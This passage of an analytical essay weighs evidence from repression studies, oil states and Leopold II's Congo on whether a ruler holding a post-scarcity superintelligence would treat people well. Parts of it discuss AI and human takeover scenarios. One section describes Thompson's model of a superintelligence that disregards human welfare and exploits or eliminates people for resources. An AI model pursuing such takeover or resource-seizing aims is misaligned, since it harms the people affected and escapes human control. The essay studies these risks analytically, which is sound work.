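| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

Personalist leaders fare badly after losing power, even under democracy, perhaps because they leave no strong party or professional army to enforce a promise of immunity. They rarely negotiate their way out of power. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) argues for offering despots an easy exit, noting that more than a third of fallen rulers in sub-Saharan Africa since the Cold War have ended up exiled, jailed or dead.

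Monarchs were the safest group, but about 5 percent of them still lost their thrones each year. At that rate, leaving natural deaths aside, a new king had a 64 percent chance of losing the throne within twenty years (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). If half of those who lost it were exiled, imprisoned or killed, he had about a one in three chance of ending that way.

Wealth does not remove this danger. The Shah of Iran and Muammar Gaddafi both controlled enormous oil revenues and lost power in popular revolts. Studying rich dictators is therefore a poor way to test Herd's claim about safe ones.

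Goemans argues that leaders choose policies partly according to how they expect to lose power. In earlier work, he concluded that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after realising they were losing because they feared what would happen to them afterwards. He also describes how Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, purged his inner circle in 1978. After Amin's second-in-command had a suspicious car accident, part of the army revolted. Amin crushed the revolt and sent troops into Tanzania to pursue the surviving mutineers. Tanzanian soldiers later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting, and concluded that these were mutineers Amin's side had executed.

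In both cases, frightened rulers caused terrible harm, as Herd would expect. But Amin had provoked the mutiny by purging his own army. A violent ruler makes enemies, and his fear of them can then look like the cause of his violence.

### Rulers under more and less threat

If fear makes rulers cruel, they should treat people worse when they face more opposition. Researchers have tested this by studying repression, which includes arrests, torture, killings and restrictions meant to stop people from influencing politics. Davenport (2015), in *Licensing Repression*, reports that dissent increased repression in every quantitative study of the question, whatever the period, place or method. This result is unusually consistent for political science, but it doesn't show how a ruler would behave without any opposition, because someone who represses only when challenged may still not care about the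 people he leaves alone.

Young (2009) looked at leaders' job security directly in *State Capacity, Democracy, and the Violation of Personal Integrity Rights*. He expected leaders who might soon lose office to do whatever would quieten people quickly, even if it hurt the leaders later. He used time in office, economic growth and how often the country had removed leaders before to estimate each leader's risk of removal. He compared this risk with ratings of torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings by the state in 131 countries between 1976 and 1999.

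Leaders at greater risk had worse ratings in all six of Young's models, but the relationship was statistically significant in only three. In those three, an increase of one standard deviation in risk raised the odds of a worse rating by only about 14 to 23 percent. The estimated probability of being in the two least repressive of five categories was 53 percentage points lower for the least safe leader in the data than for the safest, but most leaders' risk was far below the maximum.

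Young called his results on job security "suggestive but not conclusive", but he raised the possibility that outsiders could reduce abuses by making repressive leaders more secure, which is close to Herd's view. His measure doesn't isolate security, because economic growth lowers a leader's estimated risk of losing office and might also reduce repression for other reasons.

Conrad and Ritter (2014) suggest why secure leaders might behave better without being kinder. They argue that human rights treaties encourage people to protest and make courts more effective. A leader who could easily lose power worries mostly about protesters and represses them. A secure leader has less to fear from protesters, so the risk of a court case matters more. A post-scarcity ruler would have nothing to fear from protesters or courts, and would lose this reason for restraint along with the reason for repression.

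Money could matter too. In the formal model in *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, civilians are most at risk from autocrats who can identify opponents cheaply but can't afford to buy support. A superintelligence would make opponents very easy to identify, but its owner could also afford to make everyone rich. Repression and buying support would both cost the ruler almost nothing, so the choice between them would depend on what the ruler wanted.

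### Less frequent but harsher repression

Ritter (2014), in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, separated how often governments repress people from how severely they do it. Using data on all states from 1990 to 2004, she found that more secure leaders were less likely to use repression, but that the violations were more severe when they did.

Her dissertation, *Conflict Processes and Courts* (2010), explains why the two might move in opposite directions. The government and a dissident group disagree over a policy, and each decides how hard to fight, knowing that the outcome may affect whether the leader stays in power. Ritter expects a group that challenges a secure leader to use severe methods, even though it foresees a severe response. This may be because a secure leader deters everyone except those who care most about the dispute.

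Whether security helps people overall depends on both how often a leader uses repression and how severe it is. Suppose an insecure leader uses repression in 40 percent of years, with an average severity of 3 in those years, and a secure leader uses it in 20 percent of years, with an average severity of 5. Security then lowers the average severity over all years from 1.2 to 1.0. If the secure leader's repression has an average severity of 7 instead, the average over all years rises to 1.4.

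In Ritter's account, leaders repress people to stay in office, so we can learn little about *w*, the weight they give to other people's welfare, from their restraint when nobody challenges them. Under a post-scarcity ruler, dissent would be hopeless and might almost disappear. The police would then have little to do, whether people were contented or had given up. A ruler with very good surveillance could also stop opposition before it became visible. Such a country might record hardly any political killings even though its people were not free to object to anything.

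### When repression creates the security

Rulers don't become secure at random, and some do so by killing their opponents. A dictator might spend five years killing off the opposition and then, with it gone, rule peacefully for twenty. He would look milder once he was secure, which seems to support Herd, but his values may have been the same throughout.

Repression may help a dictator survive, while his chances of survival affect how much he represses. Abel Escribà-Folch estimated both effects in *Repression, political threats, and survival under autocracy* (2013) and found that repression does make dictators more likely to stay in power. So if secure rulers are milder or harsher than others, we can't simply take that as evidence that security made them so.

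According to Zhukov (2023), governments that defeat their challengers through repression are likely to go on governing that way. If they dismantled the police state, a new challenger could take advantage, so the ruler can never relax. A superintelligence might change that, because a ruler whom no rebel could defeat would not need prisons for protection. But it would also make a police state very cheap to run, so a ruler who remained suspicious would have little reason to dismantle it.

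Repression can also continue when it serves no clear purpose. Davenport and Loyle point out in *The States Must Be Crazy* that governments keep using it even though its effects on dissent are unpredictable. In *The Death and Life of State Repression*, Davenport and Benjamin Appel studied periods of repression between 1976 and 2006 and found that governments rarely changed course unless something disrupted the ruling group. Democratisation did much to reduce or end repression, while sanctions, military intervention and international criticism did not.

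This is discouraging for Herd, since a post-scarcity ruler could prevent both democratisation and any other disruption to the leadership. He could reply that repression persists partly because police forces and ministries have their own habits and interests, and that a ruler served by obedient machines could end it with a single order. That seems right, but the ruler would still have to want repression to end.

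### Long rule and personal rule

If secure rulers improve with time, those who stay in power for decades should become less harmful. Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden (2015) tested a similar idea in *The Dictator Effect* and found that long tenures went with slower economic growth, higher inflation and worse institutions. This does not fit the theory that insecure rulers grab whatever they can while secure ones invest in the future. However, bad institutions may be the reason some dictators stay so long, and a ruler can do economic damage without becoming crueller.

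Erica Frantz and colleagues (2020) found that repression increased as dictators concentrated power in their own hands. Herd can blame this on the danger of losing power. Personal power can protect a dictator from his colleagues, but personalist dictators are also the most likely to end up exiled, jailed or dead if they fall. Alternatively, cousin_it can blame the lack of anyone able to restrain them.

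A ruler's personal power may not make the regime last longer. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that it prolonged regimes led by the military but shortened those led by a party.

The modern dictators closest to being secure are probably those Svolik calls established autocrats, whose allies can no longer threaten them. He expects them to be rare, because a dictator has to win several struggles with his allies to become one. His examples include Stalin after the purges and Mao from about 1958.

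Stalin's record is mixed. Soviet police files list about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, at the height of the purges, and far fewer in later years. Yet he deported entire peoples during the Second World War, and the number of prisoners in Soviet camps and labour colonies peaked at about 2.5 million in the early 1950s, more than a decade after he had eliminated his rivals. Herd could fairly object that Stalin still had powerful enemies abroad, first Nazi Germany and then the United States.

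Herd attributes much of the suffering under dictators to incompetence and bad information, which he expects an honest, superintelligent AI adviser to eliminate. But Mao rejected an honest warning about the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign he launched in 1958, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. When Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him and pressed on. Mao apparently saw the criticism as a challenge to his authority. A ruler with no possible rivals might take criticism better, though pride alone might still lead him to reject it.

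### Kings who inherited power

Hereditary monarchs are the closest real cases to an heir who grows up safe. Because they didn't have to fight their way to the top, their conduct is better evidence of what power itself does to people than of what the struggle for it does.

Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that rivals were much less likely to depose a monarch where the crown passed to the eldest son. With a known heir, the elite had less reason to fear a fight over the succession, and the heir could usually wait to inherit.

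A test of Herd's claim needs this kind of comparison. The rule of succession made a king safer without his having to be popular or kill anyone, so researchers could ask whether kings protected this way treated people better. Kokkonen and Sundell, however, studied how long monarchs survived, not how kind they were.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol (2017), who examined leaders from 1874 to 2004. Economies grew faster under hereditary leaders, but only in countries where other institutions placed few limits on the ruler. They argue that a ruler who hopes to pass power to their children has a reason to care about the country's future. They also found that hereditary rule was more likely to end when the economy had done badly.

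So these dynasties stood to gain from governing well and risked losses if they didn't. A post-scarcity dynasty would have neither incentive, because it would stay rich and in power whatever happened to its subjects. The finding is a reason to expect good policy from ordinary hereditary rulers, but not to think that growing up in a palace makes anyone more benevolent.

Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer, in *History's Masters*, asked how much the individual monarch mattered. People tend to remember kings as able when their countries did well, so they relied on differences in ability that arose more or less by chance, as centuries of marriage between related royal families left some heirs less capable than others. States did better under abler monarchs, but not where parliaments limited the monarch's power.

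An unconstrained ruler's personal qualities therefore seem to matter a great deal. A superintelligence could make up for a lack of ability, but it would not change the ruler's values, and it would carry out cruel wishes as competently as kind ones. An able king was also not necessarily a kind one. Ottinger and Voigtländer count territory among their measures of success, and a king who gained land by war may have done his subjects little good and the people he conquered a lot of harm.

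### The kind of person who takes power

Surveys such as Inglehart's describe the general public, but a person who seized control of a superintelligence would not be typical of it. Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He writes that people vary enormously in how kind they are, and that those willing to take over the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Some may also be vengeful or sadistic.

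Selection of this kind can matter even if cruel people are rare. Let *q* be the share of people who are cruel, and suppose that a cruel person is *k* times as likely to take power as anyone else. The chance that the ruler is cruel is then

*qk* / (*qk* + 1 − *q*).

If *q* is 1 percent, the chance is about 9 percent when *k* is 10 and about 34 percent when *k* is 50. The LessWrong commenter put the risk of sadism at 1 percent for people in general and 10 percent for rulers, which implies a *k* of about 11.

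Nobody has measured *k*, and it probably depends on how the ruler gains power. Someone who already runs a company or a government when its AI becomes powerful may need less ruthlessness than someone who stages a coup. An heir needs none, but may resemble a parent who needed it. Davidson also thinks that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on their ultimate goals. A person could lack that respect and still want most people to do well.

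Davidson concedes part of Herd's case. People with dark triad traits often hurt others as a means to something else, and a world leader with amazing technology and plenty of everything would have less reason to. Such a person might act more morally once their power was secure. This lowers what they give up by being kind (*c*), but it doesn't raise *w* or reduce the pleasure that some people take in revenge and cruelty (*d*).

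Some readers of Davidson's LessWrong post, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, thought he was too pessimistic about people. One commented that almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power for us to know, and that most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with at least some people. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he also needed its cooperation. This commenter found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a person or an AI he preferred.

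A more hopeful reply was that once people have met their physical needs, they mostly want others to feel and behave in certain ways towards them. A ruler who wanted that would at least keep other people alive. The pessimist doubted that anyone's needs are ever fully met. Many people now consider air conditioning a necessity, which would have seemed absurd two hundred years ago. Both sides agreed that a ruler might want other people's love, but might also want to see everyone cower.

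They disagreed about whether an AI could provide the same satisfaction. The pessimist expected AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human, which would give an uncaring dictator a motive to replace the people around him. The other side guessed that most people need human company too deeply to accept a substitute. If the pessimist is right, a ruler might have no use for other people, even as an audience.

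## Rulers who do not need their subjects

A post-scarcity ruler would be completely safe and would need nothing from subjects, because machines would do the work, policing and fighting that rulers have always had to get from other people. That safety would leave the ruler with no reason to frighten people, but a ruler who doesn't need people also has no practical reason to look after them.

Most past rulers were in danger and depended on their subjects for taxes, labour and soldiers. Even the hereditary rulers whose economies grew faster lived on what their countries produced. Herd accepts that rulers have treated people according to how much they needed their loyalty, and that the owner of a superintelligence would not need it. He replies that such a ruler could make everyone rich with a single instruction. To judge whether the ruler would give it, we need to know how much of past rulers'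 care for their subjects came from goodwill and how much from need.

### Why a selfish ruler builds roads

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained why even a completely selfish ruler might look after his subjects. He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but fought off roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Roving bandits take everything they find, so people stop producing. A "stationary bandit", Olson's term for someone who settles down and takes a regular share, earns more if people have a reason to work. He also gains by stopping other thieves and paying for things that make his subjects more productive.

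Olson and Martin McGuire turned the argument into a formal model in 1996. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose that subjects produce 20√*G* when the ruler spends *G* on public goods such as roads and courts, and that the ruler takes half. The ruler's net income is

10√*G* − *G*,

which is highest at *G* = 25. Output is then 100. The subjects keep 50, and the ruler has 25 left after paying for the public goods.

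The country would be best off if the ruler spent 100 on public goods, which would raise output to 200. A selfish ruler stops earlier because he pays the full cost of each extra unit but gets only half of the output it adds. He stops at *G* = 25, where one more unit costs 1 and raises output by about 2 and his income by about 1. Under Olson's general rule, a ruler stops when the last unit raises output by the reciprocal of his share, so one who took a third would stop when it added 3.

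Security helps subjects in this theory because it makes the ruler plan further ahead. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in taxes. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last five years would collect only 40, so he does better to seize the mill. One who expects to last twenty years would collect 160, so he does better to leave it alone. Olson thought subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they wished their king a long life. But the secure king spares the mill for its taxes, and Olson added that an autocrat with no reason to consider future output has the incentives of a roving bandit.

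A post-scarcity ruler would not even want to take subjects' wealth. If the ruler's income no longer depends on subjects, a purely self-interested ruler would choose *G* = 0, and only a benevolent one would spend anything. Let *w* again be the weight the ruler gives to other people's welfare, measured here by their income. A ruler who lives on taxes will choose *G* = 25(1 + *w*)², while one who needs no taxes and lets subjects keep everything will choose *G* = 100*w*². The last column of the table adds the effect of great wealth by assuming that the ruler values a unit of their own money only a tenth as much.

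| *w* | Subjects' income if the ruler lives on taxes | If the ruler needs no taxes | If the ruler needs no taxes and is far richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 | 1,000 |

Under a ruler who lives on taxes, subjects get 50 if he is entirely selfish and 55 if he cares a little, so it would be hard to tell the two apart by his conduct. The difference becomes obvious when he doesn't need their taxes. Great wealth makes it easier for a ruler to be generous, as it does for billionaires, but it doesn't help his subjects if his *w* is zero. The subjects' zeros somewhat exaggerate their plight, since people could grow food without a government if the ruler left them some land in peace.

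Olson's model is less comforting than it looks, for two reasons. First, rulers want more than they can personally consume. Olson thought that most of the damage autocrats do comes from their appetite for military power, international prestige and more territory. A ruler without rivals could do without the armies, but might still want prestige. Second, the economist Tyler Cowen objected in the Marginal Revolution post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not act like profit-maximisers. Stalin needed Soviet farmers' grain, yet millions of them starved under his policies. Needing people is evidently not enough to make a ruler look after them, and the other motives that drove Stalin would remain in a ruler who did not need his subjects.

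### A superintelligence that collects taxes

Henry Thompson, another economist, applied Olson's argument to AI in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagined a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. A human owner whose *w* was zero would be in much the same position.

In Thompson's example, people mine zinc. If the superintelligence takes all of it at once, it gains *S*, but people then have little reason to keep mining, and it can take only *s* in each later period. If it taxes them moderately, it gets *T* in every period. Let *δ* be how much it values income in the next period compared with income now, on a scale from 0 to 1. It will choose taxes if

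*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, this requires a *δ* of at least 0.67. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient. He argues that even if it enslaved people, it would avoid needless cruelty and might pay for their health care and education, because healthy and educated slaves produce more.

None of this works unless human output is worth something to the superintelligence. Thompson defends that assumption in a footnote, using comparative advantage. Even if the superintelligence is better than people at mining zinc, its time may be worth more in interstellar engineering, so it gains by leaving the mining to them.

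But people also use land, food and energy. Suppose the superintelligence could run simple mining machines on the same land and energy, and these would bring it 50 in each period after it had taken everything from the people. Then *s* is 50, and the inequality holds only if *δ* is at least 1.2, which is impossible. The superintelligence does better to get rid of the human miners, however patient it is. Comparative advantage means that people will always be relatively good at something, but what they produce may still be worth less than what the superintelligence could get from the resources they use.

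Thompson discusses a self-sufficient superintelligence only in his conclusion. Such a system would have little reason to steal from people, though its projects might harm them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But a post-scarcity ruler would already have anything people could offer, except perhaps their affection or company.

### Oil money and accountability

Oil has given some real rulers a milder form of this independence. A small workforce, much of it foreign, can produce enormous revenue, and the money goes to whoever controls the state. Cheap AI labour would likewise remove a major force that pushes countries to serve their citizens, according to an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. The essay's main prediction is that inequality would become permanent. Alexander gives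 several reasons to doubt this, including that governments may step in. The essay's best case is a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and countries that found oil under a dictator have mostly developed differently.

No country with high oil and gas income has successfully become democratic since 1960, the political scientist Michael Ross reported in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2013). Oil also helps autocrats stay in office longer. The usual explanation is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off its challengers, while people who pay little tax make fewer demands. An experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora supports part of this explanation. A treatment focused on taxation led people to monitor officials more, but one focused on windfall revenue did not. In autocracies,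 at least 8 percent of oil and gas rents (revenue beyond the cost of production) seems to end up in personal accounts in tax havens.

Ross points out that this explanation assumes oil gives rulers more money without changing their preferences. If so, *w* does not change, and oil states show what rulers do when they have less need to please people. Other researchers think oil makes office more valuable, so rulers spend more on keeping it. A post-scarcity ruler could not lose office, so would have no reason to spend anything on keeping it.

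Researchers still disagree about whether oil causes any of this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data back to 1800, and found that the link between oil and dictatorship disappeared or even reversed. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil began to protect dictators only after the 1970s, when governments seized the profits that foreign companies had been taking. When they allowed for a change around 1980, they found the effect in Haber and Menaldo's own data. Their reply is plausible because the effect should depend on how much oil money a ruler controls, and rulers controlled much less before nationalisation.

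If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in this period, so a more useful measure is the gain relative to the trend among oil producers, which was about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, protests increased and elections became more competitive. Killings and torture by the state did not change at first, but declined sharply after about ten years. Something else could have caused these changes, but it would have had to coincide with the peak in many different countries.

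*The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses petroleum geology, which no ruler can influence, to address the problem of causation. It reports that oil impedes democracy and increases corruption, but finds no evidence that it leads to more political purges, coup attempts or internal armed conflict. If that is right, rulers who depend less on their subjects become less accountable and steal more, but do not become obviously more violent.

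The effect of oil money also depends on the institutions already in place. Brazil distributes offshore oil royalties to its municipalities almost at random, and *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) found that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. In Guyana, where large-scale oil production is recent, *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) concludes that the discovery has not fundamentally transformed politics. *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* (Brooks and Kurtz) suggests that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. The best-supported finding is that oil stabilises existing dictatorships. Even *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) accepts this, while denying that there is any consensus on a wider curse.

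### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

A ruler who answers to nobody can still treat people well, and oil states differ enormously in how well they treat their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two oil states that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards.

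In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services quickly. Child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the average for the Middle East was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the oil wealth for itself, and most people remained extremely poor. Infant mortality there was 263 per thousand in 1971 and still 109 in 2010, above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

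Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so dependence on revenue can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog attribute it to fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced rebels who wanted to overthrow them and could win mass support, and welfare was a way to keep people from joining. They then tested this idea worldwide. In oil-rich countries where such a movement appeared, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states without one. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because schools and clinics don't satisfy people who want their own state.

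Herd expects fear to make rulers worse, and threats do usually bring more repression. But these rulers also seem to have built schools and clinics because they were afraid. A ruler who could defeat any rebellion would not need to build them. The trouble for ordinary people in Equatorial Guinea may have been that Obiang did not fear them enough.

Oman's rebellion was over by the late 1970s, but child survival kept improving for decades. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes last because cutting them would give opponents a cause. Qaboos may also simply have wanted his people to live better. Only the second reason would still apply to a post-scarcity ruler, and we can't tell from mortality figures how much of the improvement was due to it.

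The rich Gulf monarchies also treat citizens and foreign workers very differently. Citizens typically get free schooling and health care, help with housing and a good chance of a government job. Most of the workers are foreigners, who make up nearly nine tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and rarely become citizens. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, which some of these states have loosened, a worker's right to stay depends on an employer. Many employers have withheld wages or kept workers' passports. Migrants still come, mostly because they can earn more than at home.

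On a simple reading of Olson, we would expect the opposite, because these states need the migrants' labour much more than they need work or taxes from their citizens. But employers can replace one migrant with another and the state can deport anyone who protests, so the need for migrant labour gives each worker little protection. Citizens are harder to replace and more dangerous to anger. Rulers may also care about citizens as their own people, which would be genuine benevolence limited to that group.

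Cost also matters, because giving everyone in Qatar what citizens get would be several times as expensive as giving it to citizens alone. A post-scarcity ruler could afford it. They would also not need cheap labour, so they would have no reason to exploit anyone for it. But a ruler who cared only about their own people could still leave everyone else with nothing, and might count only family or a few friends as their own people.

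### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium, he presided over a fairly progressive government. New World Encyclopedia's *Leopold II of Belgium* notes that in the Congo he ran a private project that used forced labour to extract rubber and ivory. His agents earned commissions on what they collected. Soldiers had to account for every bullet they fired, and some cut off the hands of women and children as evidence. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the deaths vary widely, up to about 10 million.

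cousin_it's explanation is the gap in power, which was much wider in the Congo than in Belgium. Herd answers that Leopold wanted money from rubber, which would be worthless to someone who already had everything.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita gives a third explanation in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007). He thinks a leader's policies depend on the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a ruler has 1 million francs to spend. Divided among 100 key supporters, it comes to 10,000 francs each, but among 500,000 it comes to 2. If the money could instead build a road worth 5 francs to everybody, the 100 supporters would prefer the cash and the 500,000 would prefer the road. Leopold needed broad support in Belgium but the support of only a small group in the Congo. According to *Dateline Congo*, adapted from one of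 Bueno de Mesquita's books, Leopold invested virtually nothing in improving conditions there.

Racism is another obvious explanation. To test it, Bueno de Mesquita compared Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was the same race as his subjects, but he too depended on a small coalition and looted the state. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that racism is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain such rule. The comparison is stronger evidence about the looting than about the deaths, because Mobutu's regime, though brutal, did not kill on the scale of the rubber trade. Racism may have made Leopold and his agents more willing to kill for profit.

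One man ruled both countries at the same time, so his general character cannot explain the contrast. But the countries also differed in almost every other way.

| | Belgium | Congo |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on Leopold | A constitution and a parliament | Almost none inside the country |
| Whose support he needed | The general public | A small group of supporters |
| What he stood to gain by abuse | Little | Rubber and ivory |
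| His relation to the people | His own nation | Africans in a country he never visited |

Nobody can say how much each difference mattered, because there are only two countries and they differ in at least four ways. The explanations are also partly compatible, since rubber gave Leopold a motive and the lack of limits let him act on it. A post-scarcity ruler would not have that motive but would have much more opportunity.

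Fear is a weaker explanation, because no rebel in the Congo could reach Leopold in Brussels and he was in little danger of losing his Belgian throne. He had money troubles in the colony's early years, but he kept the system going after it became profitable and spent much of the proceeds on buildings. Giving up those buildings would have saved an enormous number of people, so he must have given Congolese lives extremely little weight, though any weight above zero is enough for Herd's cheapness argument.

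The Congolese resisted but could not remove Leopold. World opinion and the Belgian parliament forced him to give up the colony in 1908, and the Belgian state took over. The worst of the rubber terror subsided, although forced labour continued and the Congolese still had no vote. So outsiders who can put pressure on a ruler can give his subjects some protection, even when the subjects have little power themselves. The subjects of a post-scarcity ruler would have no such outsiders to protect them.

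cousin_it concedes that Leopold may be a poor analogy, because someone with a superintelligence would not be under economic pressure to exploit anybody. He suggests the early United States and the Native Americans instead. The settlers mostly did not need Native Americans' labour, and drove them off or killed them. Herd replies that the settlers wanted land, so this was again a conflict over resources. That is true, but it shows that people whose work is worthless to the powerful can still be in the way. A ruler with whole galaxies to use would have less reason to covet anyone's land, unless the ruler particularly wanted the Earth.

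Herd and Bueno de Mesquita largely agree that a secure ruler can act on their own preferences. Herd expects a post-scarcity ruler's treatment of subjects to depend entirely on those preferences. In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, such a ruler would have nobody in their winning coalition and could spend all the wealth as they liked. Bueno de Mesquita writes that autocrats are most at risk in their first year or two, and that those who survive it are free "to show their true colors".

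They disagree about what such rulers usually want. Bueno de Mesquita thinks that few autocrats have been civic-minded, and gives Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and China's Deng Xiaoping as exceptions. Others, such as Mao and Fidel Castro, seem to have wanted to help the poor but had bad ideas about how. Most, including Mobutu and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, apparently just looted the state. This is one scholar's impression of a few famous men, all of whom had to fight for power, and nobody has systematically counted how many rulers fit each description. If it is roughly right, a superintelligent adviser would have been most useful to the subjects of rulers like Mao and Castro, provided those rulers listened to it. It would have done much less for the subjects of Marcos or Mobutu, because neither man was trying to help his people.
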